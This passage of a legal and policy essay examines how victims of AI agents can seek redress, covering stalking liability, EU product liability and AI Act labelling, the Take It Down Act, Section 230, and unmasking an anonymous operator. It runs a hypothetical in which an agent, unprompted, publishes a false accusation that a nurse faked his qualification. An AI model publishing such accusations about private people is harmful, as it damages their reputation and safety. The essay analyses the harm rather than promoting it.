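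An older American case offers another possible basis for claims against companies that help find people. In 1999, a man paid an internet information broker to find out where a young woman worked, then went there and killed her. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), New Hampshire's Supreme Court held that the broker owed her a duty of reasonable care because stalking was a foreseeable result of selling such information. A company that sells an agent for finding people could face a similar argument. The argument is harder to make about a general assistant, because most of its users have other purposes, but repeated requests about one private person might make the danger foreseeable.

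The EU has updated its product liability rules to cover software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt them. The new rules apply to physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. A false accusation that only damages someone's reputation doesn't qualify. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

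### What platforms must remove or label

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

The law would help a woman if someone used Grok to produce a realistic nude image of her. It would probably not cover most of the pictures of women in lingerie or bikinis, because it defines intimate images narrowly. It doesn't cover home addresses or written accusations. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American platforms from liability for most written content that their users publish, but the protection doesn't clearly extend to text that a platform's own model wrote.

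In the EU, a host that knows about illegal content and leaves it online can lose its legal protection. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Indicator reported in June that the European Commission was seeking signatories for a code of practice on these duties, which were due to take effect in August 2026. The Commission had earlier proposed giving providers extra time to add the marks to content from existing systems.

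The AI Act does less about the person who runs an agent. Its duties for users of AI systems don't apply to personal, non-professional activity, which could exempt someone who runs an agent as a hobby. The developer's duties apply even to free software, but an operator can remove a label from free software before running it. A label also wouldn't repair much of the damage. If people come to Reed's house because of a post, it matters little to him whether the post was labeled as AI-written.

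### A claim against an anonymous operator

Suppose an agent publishes a post on an American blogging service claiming that Reed, a UK nurse, faked his qualification. The agent's operator is anonymous, didn't ask for the post and never read it. Reed can easily disprove the accusation, because the UK's register of nurses is public.

Reed first asks the service to delete the post. It may agree, but if it refuses, Section 230 usually protects it from an American defamation claim. Reed then has to find the operator. He can ask an American court to order the service to reveal what it knows about the account. Before ordering this, courts there often require some evidence for the claim and give the anonymous person a chance to object, which protects critics from companies that only want to unmask them.

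If Reed succeeds, he may get an email address and a network address. The agent may have opened the email account itself, and the network address may belong to a company that rents out computers. He would then need another court order for that company's payment records. If the operator paid with an ordinary bank card, he may get a name. If they used a stolen card or a service that keeps no records, he can't take the claim further. In England, he generally has only one year from publication to start a defamation claim, so delays may leave him too late to sue.

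Once Reed has the operator's name, he could sue in England if the operator lives there. He would have to show that the post had caused or was likely to cause serious harm to his reputation, which an accusation like this could easily do if his employer or patients read it. If the operator lives in the United States, an English judgment may be of little use, because American courts won't enforce foreign defamation judgments that don't meet US free-speech standards. Reed would probably have to sue there, prove fault and pay American lawyers.

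Even if Reed wins, the operator may not have the money to pay him. A claim that looks strong at every stage can still be likely to fail overall. For example, if Reed had a hypothetical 70% chance at each of five independent stages (finding the operator, getting the case before the right court, proving fault, proving harm and collecting the money), his chance of getting through them all would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

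The model's provider could help identify the operator if its records link the post to a customer. But the operator may have switched between providers, as MJ Rathbun's did, and Reed wouldn't know which one to ask. If the operator ran an open-weight model on a private computer, no provider would have records of it. Reed's most likely obstacle is not knowing who the operator is, so a rule requiring the blogging service to verify the operator of every automated account would help him more than a new ground for suing.

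### Objections from free speech and the press

Reporters compile facts about people for a living, so restrictions on profiling can also restrict journalism. Indicator, a publication that covers harms from AI, is also working with a developer on AI tools for investigators. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, so an American law against compiling public facts would probably face a serious constitutional challenge.

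The EU's GDPR addresses this objection by requiring member states to make exceptions for journalism. In *Buivids* (2019), the European Court of Justice held that a man who filmed police officers and posted the video online might qualify, although he wasn't a professional journalist. Harassers may also call themselves journalists, so courts have to examine what someone published and why.

A second objection is that officials will use privacy laws to avoid scrutiny. A New Jersey reporter discovered that a city's police director lived about two hours away. He wanted to publish the director's address, but a state law protects the home addresses of police officers. In *Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025), the state's Supreme Court upheld the law as applied to him. He could still report which town the director lived in, and that was enough to make his point. The decision closely matches David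 Douglas' view that a justified exposure should reveal only what is needed to show the wrongdoing. Some journalists would reply that a judge shouldn't decide which details a story needs, and that readers can check an exact address more easily than the name of a town.

Laws against coordinated abuse carry a similar risk. According to Indicator, lawmakers in the Philippines approved an act in 2026 against troll farms, bot networks and other organised deception, and Human Rights Watch warned that the government could use it to silence dissent. It is easy to accuse critics of running bots and hard for them to disprove it, because a critic whose supporters all post on the same day may look much like the operator of a botnet.

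Quick removal can also silence lawful speech. A platform with 48 hours to respond to a complaint has good reason to delete before checking, since it risks a penalty for leaving an illegal image online and usually none for removing a legal one. A short deadline is easier to defend for nude images, which a moderator can often recognise, than for accusations, where someone has to find out what is true. For a home address, a platform could hide the post while it investigates. The delay would rarely hurt a journalist much, because few stories depend on readers knowing the address.
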